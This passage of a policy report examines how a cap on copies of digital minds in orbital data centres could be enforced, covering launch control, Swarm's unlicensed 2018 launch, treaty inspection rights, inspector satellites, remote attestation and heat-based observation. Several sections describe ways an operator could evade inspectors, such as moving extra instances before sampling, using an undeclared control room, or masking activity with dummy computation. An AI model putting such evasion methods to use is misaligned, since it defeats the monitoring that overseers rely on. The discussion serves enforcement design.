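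The government depends on SpaceX too. NASA and the military use its rockets, so a threat to ground them all would be hard to believe. A threat to ground only the computing satellites would be more credible, but carrying it out would still hurt a company that investors valued at well over a trillion dollars when it went public in June.

American policy is moving towards refusing fewer launches. According to Forethought, two executive orders in 2025 told agencies to speed up or drop environmental reviews of launches. Pawlyk (2026), in *FAA seeks to ease environmental reviews for commercial space launches*, reports that the FAA has begun to do so. The Trump administration argues that red tape could make the country lose a new space race. A government that thinks it is racing China will find it hard to block its own country's launches over what the computers on board might run, and China's leaders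 could reason the same way.

An agreement between the United States and China would solve much of this, and two governments can agree more easily than twenty. Launch control would be easiest to apply in the next few years, when the United States might not even need China's cooperation to limit very large fleets. But that period may end before anyone builds a digital mind, because China may have its own heavy rocket by then, and other countries may follow.

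### Cutting off a fleet's supplies

Launch control might also work against a fleet already in orbit, because satellites wear out and the owner has to replace them. Suppose a company ignores its cap, and every launching country refuses to carry its replacement satellites. At Forethought's failure rate of 9% a year, 62% of the fleet's computing would still work after five years, half after a little more than seven, and 39% after ten.

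The outcome depends heavily on the failure rate, which could be different in orbit.

| Yearly loss | Computing left after five years | Time until half is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 13.5 years |
| 9% | 62% | 7.3 years |
| 20% | 33% | 3.1 years |

These figures leave out fuel limits and atmospheric drag on low satellites, both of which would shorten the fleet's life. In Forethought's cost model, orbital hardware is replaced after five years. But several years is a long time to wait for a law to take effect. A mind with a speed-up factor of 100 would experience more than seven centuries before the fleet lost half its computing.

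An owner who expected the ban could prepare for it by launching 60% more satellites than necessary, which would leave enough working chips after five years. Better software might also make up for the losses. If it cut the computing each mind needed by 9% a year, the fleet could run the same number of minds until its satellites fell out of orbit.

The ban would hurt a commercial operator much sooner, because its customers would start leaving long before half its fleet had failed. SpaceX would probably give in within months, but an owner who mainly wanted to keep a group of minds running could hold out for years.

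The digital minds might suffer most. As chips failed, the owner would have to slow some minds down, or stop them and keep their files. A government that imposed the cap to protect digital minds would be enforcing it by gradually shutting them off, and the owner would choose which ones to shut off first.

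## What do unauthorised and unregistered satellites show about enforcement?

In January 2018, the Californian startup Swarm Technologies put four satellites into orbit even though the FCC had refused to license them a month earlier. The Space Review's *Unlicensed swarms in space* (2018) describes this as, on the best evidence available, the first unauthorised launch of a commercial satellite. The FCC found out within two months and penalised the company within a year, but the satellites stayed in orbit.

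### How Swarm launched without a licence

Swarm planned to sell cheap data links for devices such as ship trackers and farm sensors. Its first satellites, the SpaceBEEs, measured 10 by 10 by 2.8 centimetres. According to Pillsbury's *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (2019), Swarm applied in April 2017 to operate four of them with two ground stations.

The FCC refused in December. It feared that the US military's tracking network could not follow such small objects reliably, so operators of other satellites wouldn't know when to move them out of the way. Swarm had offered to fit GPS units and radar reflectors. Howell's *Four Cubesats Snuck into Orbit Without Regulatory Approval, FCC Says* gives the FCC's reply that the GPS reports would end when a satellite stopped working, and that only a small part of the military network used the radar band the reflectors were made for.

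On 12 January 2018, an Indian rocket carried the SpaceBEEs into orbit along with dozens of other small satellites. The SpaceBEEs then began exchanging data with Swarm's ground stations in Georgia, which had no licence for this either. Four days before the launch, Swarm had applied to fly a different set of satellites. The FCC approved that application in February, unaware that the first four were already in orbit.

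On 7 March, 54 days after the launch, the FCC told Swarm by email that it had set the new approval aside. The email, Serafini (2018), *STA 0026-EX-ST-2018 Grant Set Aside*, cites the company's "apparent unauthorized launch and operation of four satellites". The FCC has said that Swarm admitted the launch only after the agency discovered it, but its order on the case doesn't explain how the agency found out.

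Public information pointed to Swarm as the operator. India's space agency had listed four American satellites called SpaceBee among the rocket's cargo, without naming an operator. Swarm's rejected application used almost the same name and specified the same rocket. *FCC Accuses Stealthy Startup of Launching Rogue Satellites* (Harris, 2018) identified the company two days after the FCC's email.

### The penalty

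Swarm settled with the FCC in December 2018. In the settlement, set out in the FCC's *In the Matter of Swarm Technologies, Inc* (2018), Swarm admitted breaking the law, paid $900,000 and accepted a five-year compliance plan. It also had to report to the FCC before every launch for three years, according to Fortune (2018). Behind the Black's *FCC fines company $900K for unapproved satellite launch* describes separate reports when Swarm booked a rocket, shipped the satellites and had them fitted to the rocket, and another around the time of launch.

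During the investigation, Swarm also disclosed offences unrelated to the launch. It had tested its radios without permission, using weather balloons that sent data to the ground and to cars driving around Palo Alto. This is encouraging for a copy cap, because most breaches would happen inside a computer, where nobody could see them from the ground, but a company under investigation may have to reveal them.

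The $900,000 fine was small. The commissioners had rejected a lower sum that their staff had negotiated, but O'Rielly, in *Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly*, still thought the fine was "probably not significant enough to deter future behavior". He expected the bad press to be a stronger deterrent.

A fine of that size would do little to deter a company from breaking a copy cap. In the earlier example, uncapped digital accountants in orbit charged $10 an hour and cost a little over $2 an hour to run. A satellite running 120 of them around the clock would make $900,000 in profit in about six weeks, and a thousand such satellites would make it in about an hour. To be an effective deterrent, the fine would have to grow with the number of illegal instances and the time they ran.

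The delay may have hurt Swarm more than the fine. Swarm lost approval for a planned April launch, and by June it was telling the FCC that it "urgently needs" to demonstrate its network to partners and investors, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Swarm Asks FCC for Permission to Have Its Rogue Satellites Phone Home*.

### Swarm's later licences and sale

The FCC did not shut Swarm out for long. When it settled the case, it chose not to hold a hearing on whether the company was fit to be licensed. IEEE Spectrum reported that Swarm applied the next day to operate 150 satellites almost identical to the SpaceBEEs.

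This time Swarm had better evidence. The SpaceBEEs had turned out to be at least as visible to radar as some larger satellites. A study that Swarm paid for, by the tracking company LeoLabs, found that LeoLabs' radars could detect them more than once a day on average. The illegal launch had therefore helped Swarm answer the original objection to launching the satellites. An operator of digital minds might likewise start the minds first and then present a year without incidents as proof that the cap was unnecessary.

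The FCC granted the licence in October 2019. Three conditions in the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion, Order and Authorization* (2019) could serve as models for a copy cap:

- Swarm could deploy no more than 600 satellites over the life of the licence, including replacements.
- It had to report within 30 days if more than a tenth of its satellites failed early.
- The licence was subject to change if the FCC later adopted new rules.

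The last condition is the most useful, because a similar one in an orbital data centre's licence could allow a cap adopted years after launch to apply to satellites already in orbit.

SpaceX had objected that Swarm's application understated the risk from debris, but it bought the company two years later. Swarm had launched most of its 150 satellites by 16 July 2021, the date of the merger agreement according to Swarm and SpaceX's *Description of Proposed Transaction, Public Interest Statement, and Related Demonstrations*. The founders became senior directors at SpaceX, and neither company disclosed the price, according to Capacity Media. NewSpace Index's *Swarm Technologies* counts 189 launched satellites and lists the constellation as retired.

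### Why nobody stopped the launch

The FCC could refuse a licence, but it had no power over a launch pad in India, and the FAA's payload review may not apply to foreign launches.

The next safeguard was Spaceflight Industries, the American broker that booked the satellites onto the rocket. Its president, Curt Blake, told reporters that he had assumed nobody would launch without approval and thought of this as "a self-regulation function". The broker had relied on Swarm, which had a reason to mislead it, and Blake later said that Swarm had misrepresented its regulatory status.

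India, as a launching state, would have shared the liability if a SpaceBEE had hit something, so it had a reason to check the paperwork. Any checks it made did not stop the launch. Its space agency publicly described the satellites as American communications devices, and a phone call to the FCC would have revealed that the application had failed.

Tracking the SpaceBEEs worked, but it didn't help the regulator. LeoLabs was following them automatically before it knew they were unusual, and the US military listed them in its public catalogue. But the people who tracked satellites weren't checking licences, and the FCC approved Swarm's second application while the first four satellites were in orbit. The Space Review called for better links between the agencies that monitor space and those that issue licences.

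Some of these gaps have narrowed. Spaceflight Industries and the launch company Rocket Lab both said they would not fly unlicensed satellites. In April 2018, the FCC warned launch companies that they might have to remove an unlicensed satellite from a rocket, which could disrupt the launch for every other customer. Henry's *FCC Issues Warning in Wake of Swarm's Unauthorized Launch* reports that the agency also told them to be careful with operators who sought another country's approval late in their preparations. New draft licensing rules that the FCC released in July 2026 would require operators to share tracking data.

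### The tardigrades on Beresheet

A launch can also have every approval and still carry something that few people know about. Beresheet, a lander built by the Israeli non-profit SpaceIL, crashed on the Moon on 11 April 2019. Nearly four months later, the public learned that it had carried thousands of dehydrated tardigrades, animals up to about a millimetre long that can survive for decades without water. Scientific American's *Tardigrades Were Already on the Moon* reports that it also carried human hair and blood samples.

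The water bears aboard Beresheet belonged to the Arch Mission Foundation, which wants to store a backup of human knowledge off Earth. Its founder described them to *WIRED* in August 2019, according to CTech's *Beresheet May Have Unleashed a Horde of Water Bears on the Moon* (2019). They travelled in a package the size of a DVD, along with 30 million pages of information.

The late publicity suggests how easily someone could have deceived the officials who reviewed the launch, though it doesn't prove that anyone did. Officials who rely on an applicant's description and on figures for size and weight are unlikely to find a pinch of dried animals inside a sealed archive.

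Software would be harder still to find because it adds no weight. The 30 million pages could as easily have included the file of a digital mind. Carrying the stored file would not break a copy cap, but somebody could later run it on any suitable computer nearby. The computer would be difficult to conceal because its radiators and solar panels would be far larger than a weather satellite's, and a reviewer would notice the difference.

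### Unlicensed, unregistered and untracked

The SpaceBEEs were unlicensed but tracked, although news reports called them "rogue" satellites, which could suggest that nobody knew where they were. A satellite can be unlicensed, unregistered or untracked without having the other two problems.

| Problem | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed | permission from a national regulator | the four SpaceBEEs |
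| Unregistered | an entry in the UN register | ten Iridium satellites launched from China |
| Untracked | knowledge of where the object is | old rocket stages far from Earth |

Most satellites are registered. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell, who catalogues everything launched into space, counted 7,575 payloads launched by the end of 2016. In *Registration of Satellites with the United Nations*, he reports that governments had registered 7,106 of them (93.8%) by December 2017. The share could be quite different today, because there are now about twice as many active satellites as there were payloads in his whole count. Anyone can look up a satellite's registration in the online index described in UNOOSA's *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space*.

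A satellite may be missing from the register only because its state has not reported it yet. The Registration Convention requires states to report "as soon as practicable" but sets no deadline, so McDowell allowed them at least eleven months before counting a satellite as missing.

Secrecy explains few of the 469 gaps. The table *Unregistered Satellites* lists only 20 as probably deliberate, including two Soviet weapons tests and six failed Soviet planetary missions. In another 87 cases, the launching state seems to have thought the object didn't need registering, often because it was an instrument package or a small satellite released by a larger one. States can also easily neglect to register objects, since the convention has no penalty for it.

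Sometimes it is unclear which state should register a satellite. *Complications* mentions ten unregistered satellites that the American company Iridium launched on Chinese rockets, so each country could have left registration to the other. Sales in orbit cause similar confusion, but governments can resolve it if they choose to. After a Swedish buyer acquired the British satellite Marcopolo 1, the two countries moved its registration to Sweden in 1999, even though buying a satellite in orbit doesn't make the buyer's country a launching state.

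Although these numbers are small, a missing registration would still matter for a copy cap. Without a state of registry, several governments might each argue that someone else is responsible for a computer in space.

Being untracked is the most serious of the three problems, but a large object near Earth is unlikely to go untracked. Tracking is much worse farther out. McDowell (2019), in *Further Out*, notes that no organisation is responsible for tracking objects in deep space, and that astronomers searching for asteroids sometimes find these objects by accident.

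### From small satellites to data centres

An unlicensed data centre in orbit would be far easier to catch than a SpaceBEE, because SpaceX's planned AI1 satellite would weigh thousands of times as much as one of Swarm's. Nobody could overlook a Starship full of AI1s, though a broker might overlook four small satellites among dozens. Telescopes would detect the AI1s within days, even if they were unregistered.

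Penalties would also reach most of the companies now planning such satellites. Swarm gave in because it had offices, investors and ground stations in the United States and needed the FCC's permission for everything it wanted to do next. SpaceX, Blue Origin and Starcloud are in the same position. The FCC would not have this leverage over an owner who had already launched enough satellites and had nothing left in the United States.

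But the FCC's penalties did not change what was in orbit. Swarm expected the SpaceBEEs to stay up for four and a half to five years, until drag from the thin upper atmosphere brought them down, and nobody removed them sooner. In 2023, the television company DISH paid $150,000 for leaving an old satellite that had run short of fuel 122 km above its working orbit instead of the promised 300 km. The satellite is still there, and the FCC says in its *Satellite Licensing and Enforcement Involving Non-Governmental Entities* that moving or refuelling it is not currently practicable.

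Breaking a copy cap would be easier to put right, at least if the operator cooperated. A company could stop its extra instances by radio in minutes and keep their files, without moving a satellite. A delay in enforcement would still matter to fast minds. For a mind running 100 times faster than a human's, the eleven months between Swarm's launch and its settlement would last more than ninety years.

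The biggest difference is that an unauthorised launch is easier to detect than a breach of a copy cap. Swarm's offence was a launch, and anyone could compare the list of satellites on the rocket with the FCC's files. An operator could break a copy cap just by starting one more program on a satellite that was licensed, registered and tracked. To find out, a regulator would need the operator's records or some way to inspect the computer.

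## Does anyone have the right to inspect a computer in space?

A government can order an inspection of satellites on its own register, but no treaty lets it inspect another country's satellite in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty lets its members visit each other's bases on the Moon and other celestial bodies, though none appears to have done so. Military satellites already approach foreign satellites without permission, sometimes to within a kilometre. These approaches can reveal the outside of a computer but not what it is running, so anyone checking compliance with a limit on copies of digital minds would need help from the operator or the country that registered the satellite.

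### What the Outer Space Treaty allows

Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty requires all "stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles" on celestial bodies to be open to representatives of other member states. Visitors must give reasonable notice so that both sides can consult and take safety precautions. The right exists only "on a basis of reciprocity", which the treaty doesn't define. It probably means that a state may turn away visitors from a country that turns away its visitors. On a stricter reading, a country with no base on the Moon has no right to visit, because it has nothing to offer in return.

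The right to inspect covers only facilities on celestial bodies, which include the Moon, planets and asteroids but not artificial satellites. Member states could therefore inspect a data centre on the lunar surface but not an identical one in lunar orbit. Any member state may inspect Lonestar's data store, which is inside a dead lander on the Moon.

It is also unclear what "open" means for a computer. Visitors could presumably walk around the racks and count them. But the article doesn't mention data, and an owner would argue that the right to enter the building doesn't include the right to log in.

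The other articles provide even less access. Under Article IX, a state that expects its plans to interfere harmfully with other countries' activities in space must consult them first, and a state worried about another's plans may request a consultation. Neither rule gives anyone access, and running too many digital minds wouldn't interfere with other countries' satellites. Under Article X, states must consider requests to observe the flight of their space objects, but any observation requires terms that both sides accept. Under Article XI, states agree to tell the UN and the public about the nature and results of their activities "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", which still allows them to keep a lot secret.

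According to the U.S. State Department's *Outer Space Treaty*, Western governments proposed an inspection system for outer space in August 1957. The Soviet Union, which was testing its first intercontinental missile and about to launch the first satellite, did not accept the proposal. In 1963 the United States supported a UN resolution against putting nuclear weapons in orbit, even though it had no provisions for verification, because American officials thought their tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit well enough. This tracking would not reveal whether a computer in orbit was running more copies of a digital mind than a cap allowed.

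In June 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted rival drafts of the Outer Space Treaty. The American draft covered only celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of space, a scope the Americans later accepted. Access to facilities on celestial bodies was among the last points the negotiators settled. The treaty they signed applies everywhere in space, but it grants a right to visit only facilities on celestial bodies.

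States have had little chance to use that right. Only twelve people have walked on the Moon, all of them American, and the last left in 1972. The Apollo 12 astronauts did visit an older probe, Surveyor 3, and brought parts of it home, but it was American too. *Artículo XII*, Smith's legal commentary on the article, has a section on similar practice elsewhere but none on visits under the article itself.

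### The Moon Agreement and the Antarctic Treaty

Article 15 of the UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979), usually called the Moon Agreement, goes further by letting each member check that the others are complying, whether alone, with another member's help or through the UN. It drops the condition of reciprocity, as the Space Studies Institute pointed out in 1980. If a member suspects a breach and asks for consultations, the other side must begin them without delay.

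The agreement also covers orbits around the Moon, and it applies the same rules to every other celestial body in the solar system except the Earth. A computer orbiting the Moon or Mars would arguably be open to inspection, but one orbiting the Earth would not. Members must report each year whether the purpose of any lunar station has changed, which could help reveal that a scientific computer had been converted to run digital minds.

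But Wikiwand's *Moon Treaty* lists only 17 parties as of May 2024, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. The agreement therefore doesn't bind the countries most likely to build a large computer near the Moon.

A much stronger right exists in Antarctica. Article VII of *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) gives observers "complete freedom of access at any time" to every part of the continent. They may inspect all stations and equipment, as well as ships and aircraft loading or unloading there, and may also observe from the air. While they work, only their own country has jurisdiction over them. The twelve original members may send observers, as may later members that do substantial research in Antarctica. Countries do use this right. Australian teams, for example, have carried out inspections on 12 occasions since 1963, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty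 inspections*.

President Eisenhower proposed in 1960 that the principles of the Antarctic Treaty should apply in space. For a copy cap, the most important difference between that treaty and the Outer Space Treaty is whether inspectors must give notice. A government might struggle to hide a missile base even with a month's warning, but a company with an hour's warning could stop its extra instances, comply with the cap during the visit and restart them from stored files afterwards.

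### Satellites that inspect other satellites

States have observed each other's satellites without permission. They have done this with inspector satellites, which are spacecraft that approach others to observe them closely. The table lists some of the better-documented approaches, including a few in which the inspector and target belonged to the same country or the target's owner had agreed.

| Date | Inspector | Target | Closest reported distance | Agreed? |
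|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2003 | XSS-10 (US) | its own rocket's upper stage | 50 m | yes |
| October 2017 – January 2018 | Luch (Russia) | Athena-Fidus (France and Italy) | 12.5 km | no |
| January 2020 | Cosmos 2543 (Russia) | USA 245 (US) | 20 km | no |
| January 2022 | USA 270 (US) | two Shiyan-12 satellites (China) | – | no |
| 2024 | ADRAS-J (Japan) | a spent Japanese rocket stage | about 15 m | yes |
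| October 2026 | Kosmos 2612 (Russia) | ICEYE-X36 (US-registered) | under 1 km | no |

The main American inspection satellites belong to the Geosynchronous Space Situational Awareness Program (GSSAP). The Secure World Foundation's *U.S. Military and Intelligence Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2024) describes three pairs, launched in 2014, 2016 and 2022, which drift just above and below the geostationary belt. Russian tracking data suggest that they have made hundreds of manoeuvres and approached more than a dozen working satellites. A Chinese paper from 2023 reports at least 14 uncoordinated approaches to six Chinese satellites. When an American satellite approached two Chinese ones in January 2022, the two moved apart, according to Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies.

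Russia's Luch spent more than nine years visiting other countries' communications satellites, probably to intercept their signals. Meduza's *From Cold War interceptors to Ukraine* (2026) reports that it parked near at least 22 of them between 2014 and 2021, usually about 70 km away. It went much closer to Athena-Fidus, a military satellite, and *Luch (Olymp) / Athena-Fidus* records that the French defence minister publicly condemned the approach. A successor, Luch 2, came well within 10 km of European satellites in 2023, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Russian Military and Intelligence Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2024).

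China began practising satellite inspection in 2008, when astronauts aboard Shenzhou 7 released a small satellite called BX-1. The Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Military and Intelligence Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2024) also describes a series of approaches between two Shijian satellites in 2010. In the second half of 2025, China probably tested refuelling one satellite from another, according to the Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026). Integrity Flash's *China Practices Sustained Rendezvous Operations in a Starlink-Dominated Orbit* (2026) reports the newest case, in low orbit. On 25 November 2026, two Shiyan-32 satellites were again in nearly identical orbits, and this time they stayed together for an extended period instead of making a brief pass. An inspector would need the same skill to watch a target for days.

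Companies can also inspect objects in orbit at close range. In 2024 the Japanese company Astroscale flew its ADRAS-J satellite around a rocket stage that had been drifting since 2009, and by the end of the year it had come within about 15 metres. The stage had no working radio or navigation equipment to guide the satellite, so an owner could not prevent such an approach merely by switching off a beacon.

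### The approach to ICEYE-X36

In October 2026, the Russian military satellite Kosmos 2612 made the closest known approach to an unwilling target in low orbit. The target was ICEYE-X36, a 90-kilogram radar satellite on the American register that belongs to the Finnish company ICEYE, which supplies images to Ukraine's defence ministry. According to RUSI's *Checkmate?*, Kosmos 2612 and three other Russian military satellites had moved into its orbital plane in late May. Kosmos 2612 changed altitude on 29 September and again on 11 October, then made small adjustments from 13 to 15 October until the two orbits matched (Space Scout's *Russian Military Satellite Flies Within Kilometer of American Satellite Supporting Ukrainian Military* (2026)).

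Nobody outside the two operators seems to know exactly how close the Russian satellite came to the Iceye satellite. The Insider's *Russian military satellite comes within 26 meters of U.S.-Finnish spacecraft* (2026) takes its figure from an online monitoring service. The 26-metre figure is far too precise if America 2.0's *Space War Watch* (2026) is right that public tracking data can't resolve gaps below about 2 km. Aviation Week's *Russian Satellite Maneuvers In Close Proximity of Iceye Satellite* gives a distance of less than a kilometre, which is more believable. A photograph shows the two satellites just over a kilometre apart, but it may not have been taken at their closest approach.

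The American company Vantor took that photograph from another satellite. A government that only wanted a picture of an orbital data centre could therefore buy the picture without sending an inspector or alarming the owner.

Inspecting a large constellation up close would also be slow. Kosmos 2612 needed 18 days from its first big manoeuvre to its approach on 17 October, and it was already in the right orbital plane. At that rate, one inspector could visit about 20 satellites a year, so visiting each of a million Starmind satellites annually would take 50,000 inspectors. Satellites that follow each other around the same orbit would be quicker to visit, but the inspectors would still have to choose a sample.

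### Why approach is neither forbidden nor welcome

No state can claim the space around its satellite as territory, and the Outer Space Treaty sets no minimum distance between satellites. Space Scout calls Russia's approach to ICEYE-X36 a likely violation of international law. The best argument for that is the treaty's Article IX, which requires "due regard" for other countries' interests and consultation before harmful interference. But Russia could reply that flying nearby is not interference, and American inspection satellites have been approaching foreign satellites for years. Space Scout also describes the event as the first approach to a non-consenting target, which overlooks earlier approaches by Luch and GSSAP satellites. Tom's Hardware's *Russian military satellite closes from 200 miles to 3 miles* cites an astronomer's narrower suggestion that it may be the first in low Earth orbit.

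Owners dislike these visits for good reasons. An approaching craft can hit the satellite by accident, as the American test craft DART did in 2005. It could also be a weapon, and the owner can't tell until it acts. RAND's *How Russia Is Intercepting Communications from European Satellites* (2026) notes that the same manoeuvres are used to refuel satellites and remove debris, so intent is hard to establish. A CSIS assessment republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) warns that in a crisis other countries could mistake even commercial inspection for an attack.

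Governments tend to object to satellite approaches only when they are the target. American officials called the October approach "deliberately reckless" (Eckel, *US Accuses Russia Of 'Deliberately Reckless' Move With Military Satellite Flyby*), and Chinese researchers have described American approaches as a threat to security.

Governments have discussed norms for close approaches at the United Nations since 2020, when the General Assembly asked for views on responsible behaviour in space. Their suggestions include notifying the other operator, getting its consent and keeping a safe distance. A working group ended in 2023 without agreeing on a report, and another is due to run until 2028. A rule requiring consent would make space safer, but it would also let an operator that was breaking a copy cap refuse to have its satellite photographed. Any such rule would need an exception for inspections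 that the satellite's state of registry had accepted in advance.

### What would an inspector find on board?

An inspector could not usefully board the orbital data centres now planned, because they have no crew, no door and no socket for a visitor's cable. Close photographs can reveal damage or unexpected equipment. In 2019, for example, the US Air Force sent its satellite Mycroft to look at another American satellite that had stopped communicating, hoping to learn the state of its solar panels. The power a computer uses and the heat it gives off are some evidence of its capacity, but a chip running a digital mind looks the same as one running a weather model.

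Engineers could build satellites with a socket for inspectors to connect to if the law required it. In a 2007 American test called Orbital Express, one satellite used a robotic arm to replace components in another satellite designed for the purpose. But an inspector who connected might find only encrypted data, and the operator would still have to provide the keys.

It would be easier to ask for access from the ground, because control room staff already have the keys and a working link to every satellite. The operator can give inspectors access voluntarily, or the state of registry can order it to, if necessary with help from the country where the staff work.

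National Law Review's *When Satellites Think for Themselves* (2026) advises customers of orbital data centres not to rely on contracts that assume they can visit the hardware. It recommends certification before launch and remote attestation, in which a computer proves from a distance what software it has loaded. Each chip carries a secret key that its owner can't extract. When the chip starts, it calculates a fingerprint of its software, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program. The inspector sends a random number, and the chip signs both that number and the fingerprint with its key and sends them back. The random number stops the operator from replaying an old answer. The inspector compares the fingerprint with those of approved programs.

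This works well for a fixed program but less well for digital minds. A mind that learned from experience would keep changing, so its fingerprint would be out of date almost at once. Inspectors could instead check the fixed software that ran the minds, and require it to count the instances it runs. They would still have to agree with the operator on what counted as one instance, and trust the company that made the chips.

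Full access might also be wrong. If a digital mind has interests of its own, an inspector who reads its memory may be reading its private thoughts. To check a cap on numbers, inspectors would only have to count the minds, not read their memory. If the cap were meant to prevent suffering, a count would not be enough, and inspectors might want to question the minds themselves. The operator could arrange for only contented minds to answer, unless the inspectors chose which minds to speak to and spoke to them over a private connection.

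### What an agreed inspection regime could contain

Suppose the United States and China each agreed to run no more than a million minds in orbit and to let the other check. Each could then have about 8,300 satellites, as in the earlier example of a launch limit.

The first checks would happen before launch. They could resemble the factory inspections that a launch regulator might carry out, except that foreign inspectors would compare the satellites with the designs each country had declared. The inspectors could then watch workers load the sealed satellites onto the rocket. To allow this, the United States would probably have to change its export rules, which can treat showing technology to a foreigner as exporting it.

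After launch, each side could permit fly-bys. The inspecting side would announce its spacecraft's route, keep it at least an agreed distance away, and choose a path that would miss the target even if the engine failed. The fly-by could confirm that nobody had attached extra panels or computers in orbit. Allies have set some precedent, since the United Kingdom and France have both carried out cooperative approaches with the United States.

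Access to ground control would be the most useful part, because inspectors could count instances only there. They could check a random sample of satellites instead of all of them. If 1% of the 8,300 satellites were running more minds than declared, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those. The same sample size would work almost as well for a fleet of a million.

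The calculation assumes that the minds stay where they are. An operator who knew which satellites were in the sample could move the extra minds elsewhere in seconds or minutes. Inspectors would therefore need all the satellites to report at the same moment, without warning, and could choose afterwards which reports to check in detail. They would also need permanent offices at the control centres, because a foreign delegation's flight bookings would warn the operator of an inspection. Even then, the operator could use a second, undeclared control room to run satellites that the inspectors believed were switched off.

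### Who would accept it?

The United States and China have the most to gain from inspection, since nearly all the planned satellites belong to their companies and each would worry about the other's fleet. Fly-bys would be easy for them to accept, because they already watch each other's satellites without permission. Access to control rooms would be harder to accept, because it could expose customers' data, chip designs and military work. Both governments would also want to exempt military satellites, which would create a large loophole if either country could avoid inspection by calling a data centre military.

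Governments might find it easier to agree on inspections before they have large fleets of orbital computers. The Soviet Union rejected inspection in 1957, when it had rockets to hide, but in 1966 it accepted visits to lunar bases, which neither side had built. A government with a hundred orbital computers has less to reveal and less to lose from inspection than one with a hundred thousand.

Most other countries have no orbital data centres, so they would give up little by supporting inspection. But a treaty that only these countries joined might achieve little, as happened with the Moon Agreement, which the major space powers never ratified. These countries could still refuse to buy services from satellites that no foreign inspector had checked, and a large market such as the EU might persuade some operators to accept inspection.

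Companies may want part of such a system anyway. A bank that rents computers in orbit will want proof that the operator has not copied its data, and remote attestation could help provide it. If operators install the necessary chips to satisfy customers, regulators could later use them to enforce a law on digital minds. A small state that earns money by registering satellites would have the least reason to agree to such a law, especially if its customers are paying for secrecy.

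## What could an observer learn about a computer in space from outside?

Without the operator's help, an observer can estimate how much power a computer in space uses, and so roughly how much computing it could do, but not what it is computing. This is possible because the computer has to collect all of its power and then get rid of nearly all of it as heat. Near Earth, the panels that do this are too large to hide. At the Sun's distance from Earth, a telescope could easily detect the heat of a million digital minds, but probably not of a hundred.

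### Power in, heat out

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out that a civilisation using much of its star's light would have to give off that energy as heat, which astronomers could look for in the infrared. The same is true of a single computer. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, considers the only two ways to avoid this, storing the energy or sending it away in a beam. Storage eventually fills up, and a computer's lasers and radios carry off only a small part of the power its chips draw.

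An observer can estimate how much power the computer uses from its solar panels or its radiators. The area of the panels, multiplied by the strength of the sunlight and the efficiency of the cells, gives the most electrical power they can supply. The heat the radiators shed can be calculated from their area and temperature, using the Stefan-Boltzmann law. If a satellite gave off more heat than the sunlight falling on it could supply, it would need another source of energy, such as a nuclear reactor.

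### The ceiling for one satellite

Forethought gives figures for the solar array of a Starlink V3, a large version of SpaceX's internet satellite. The array measures 257 square metres and its cells convert 20% of sunlight into electricity. Wiring, heat, gaps between cells and other losses leave 72.1% of that:

257 m² × 1,361 W/m² × 0.20 × 0.721 ≈ 50,400 W

If a satellite with this array were a computer, it could run at most about 50 minds at one kilowatt each.

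An observer could measure the area of the satellite's solar array in a photograph but might have to guess its efficiency. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that the array produces about 60 kilowatts. The more efficient cells they want to use in their own design would produce about 93 kilowatts from the same area. Even perfect cells couldn't produce more than the 350 kilowatts of sunlight that falls on the array.

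The ceiling is most useful when applied to a whole fleet. Suppose a country declares 8,300 computing satellites of 120 kilowatts each, as in the earlier example of an inspection treaty. Other countries could count the satellites and photograph some of them without asking permission. The operator could not add much computing power without adding panels or satellites, which other countries could see.

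### What the ceiling can't show

A satellite with fifty kilowatts of computing power might be running fifty minds at ordinary speed, one mind at fifty times ordinary speed, or a weather model, or its chips might be idle. Its total heat would be almost the same if the chips were idle, because the energy that the solar panels would have delivered as electricity would heat the panels instead. An infrared camera close enough to distinguish the radiators from the panels might show the radiators cooling. But an operator could hide when its minds were running by keeping the radiators warm with meaningless calculations.

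Stray radio noise is another possible clue. The LOFAR radio telescope picked up unintended emissions from three Starlink satellites, in an observation that Van Berkel reproduces. Such noise could show that some electronics were switched on, but not necessarily the computer chips, since a satellite has many other circuits.

An observer could also learn little from the satellite's movements. The European Space Agency warns in its annual space environment report (2026) that a manoeuvre to avoid a collision can look like one that keeps a satellite on its usual path. A US general named Hague, quoted in Aerospace America's *Space Force seeks more innovations to characterize space threats, general says*, wants military trackers to find out what a satellite is doing and who owns it, as well as where it is.

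Even a perfect measurement of a computer's power use would not reliably show how much computing it does, because chips keep improving and are still far from the physical limit on efficiency. Erasing one bit of information releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at 300 kelvins (27 °C), a minimum called the Landauer limit. At that limit, one joule is enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. The earlier estimates assumed chips that perform 10¹² operations per joule. Even if each operation erased 10,000 bits, a computer at the limit would perform about 35,000 times as many operations as those chips on the same power.

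The limit falls in proportion to temperature, so a computer at 10 kelvins could do a further thirty times as much. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, could in principle go below the limit by working slowly. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* calculates that slowing one design to about 3% of full speed would cut its heat a thousandfold. An operator with enough hardware could then run fifty thousand minds instead of fifty on the same power, each at about a thirtieth of its former speed. An outside observer would see no change in the heat.

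### Who watches the space near Earth?

The United States and Russia both track objects in orbit, and ESA combines their data. On 2 November 2026, tracking networks were following about 47,360 objects (ESA, 2026). ESA estimates from models that 68,450 objects larger than 10 centimetres are in orbit, so at least 21,000 of them are not being tracked.

| Sensor | Where it looks | What it can detect |
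|---|---|---|
| Space Fence radar (US) | low Earth orbit | objects as small as a marble, according to its builder |
| Haystack radar (US) | low Earth orbit | samples of debris from about 5 mm to 30 cm |
| Upgraded telescopes in Hawaii and New Mexico (US) | medium orbits out to the region of the Moon | objects that were previously too dark or too small |
| DARC radars (US, UK and Australia) | around geostationary orbit | smaller objects than existing telescopes can, day and night |

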